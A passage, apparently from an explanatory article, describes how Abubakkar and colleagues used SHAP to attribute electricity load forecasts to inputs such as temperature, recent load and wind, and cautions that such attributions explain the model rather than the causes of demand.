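Abubakkar and colleagues also used a method called SHAP to calculate how much each input contributed to each forecast. SHAP divides the difference between a forecast and the model's average forecast among the inputs. For example, if the average is 50,000 MW and the forecast is 62,000 MW, SHAP might attribute 9,000 MW of the difference to temperature, 2,000 MW to recent load and 1,000 MW to wind.

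In ordinary hours, recent load contributed most to the forecast. In the unusual hours, temperature contributed most, and wind rose from seventh to fourth, with an average contribution 3.2 times as large as in ordinary hours. A dispatcher who saw that wind accounted for much of a load forecast could check the wind forecast before acting on the load forecast.

SHAP contributions describe how the model works, not what causes demand to change. If a model without closure data has learned to attribute the effect of closures to wind, SHAP will produce a plausible explanation for a wrong forecast. Abubakkar and colleagues leave a trial in a utility control room to future work, so it is not yet known whether the explanations help dispatchers catch a bad forecast.
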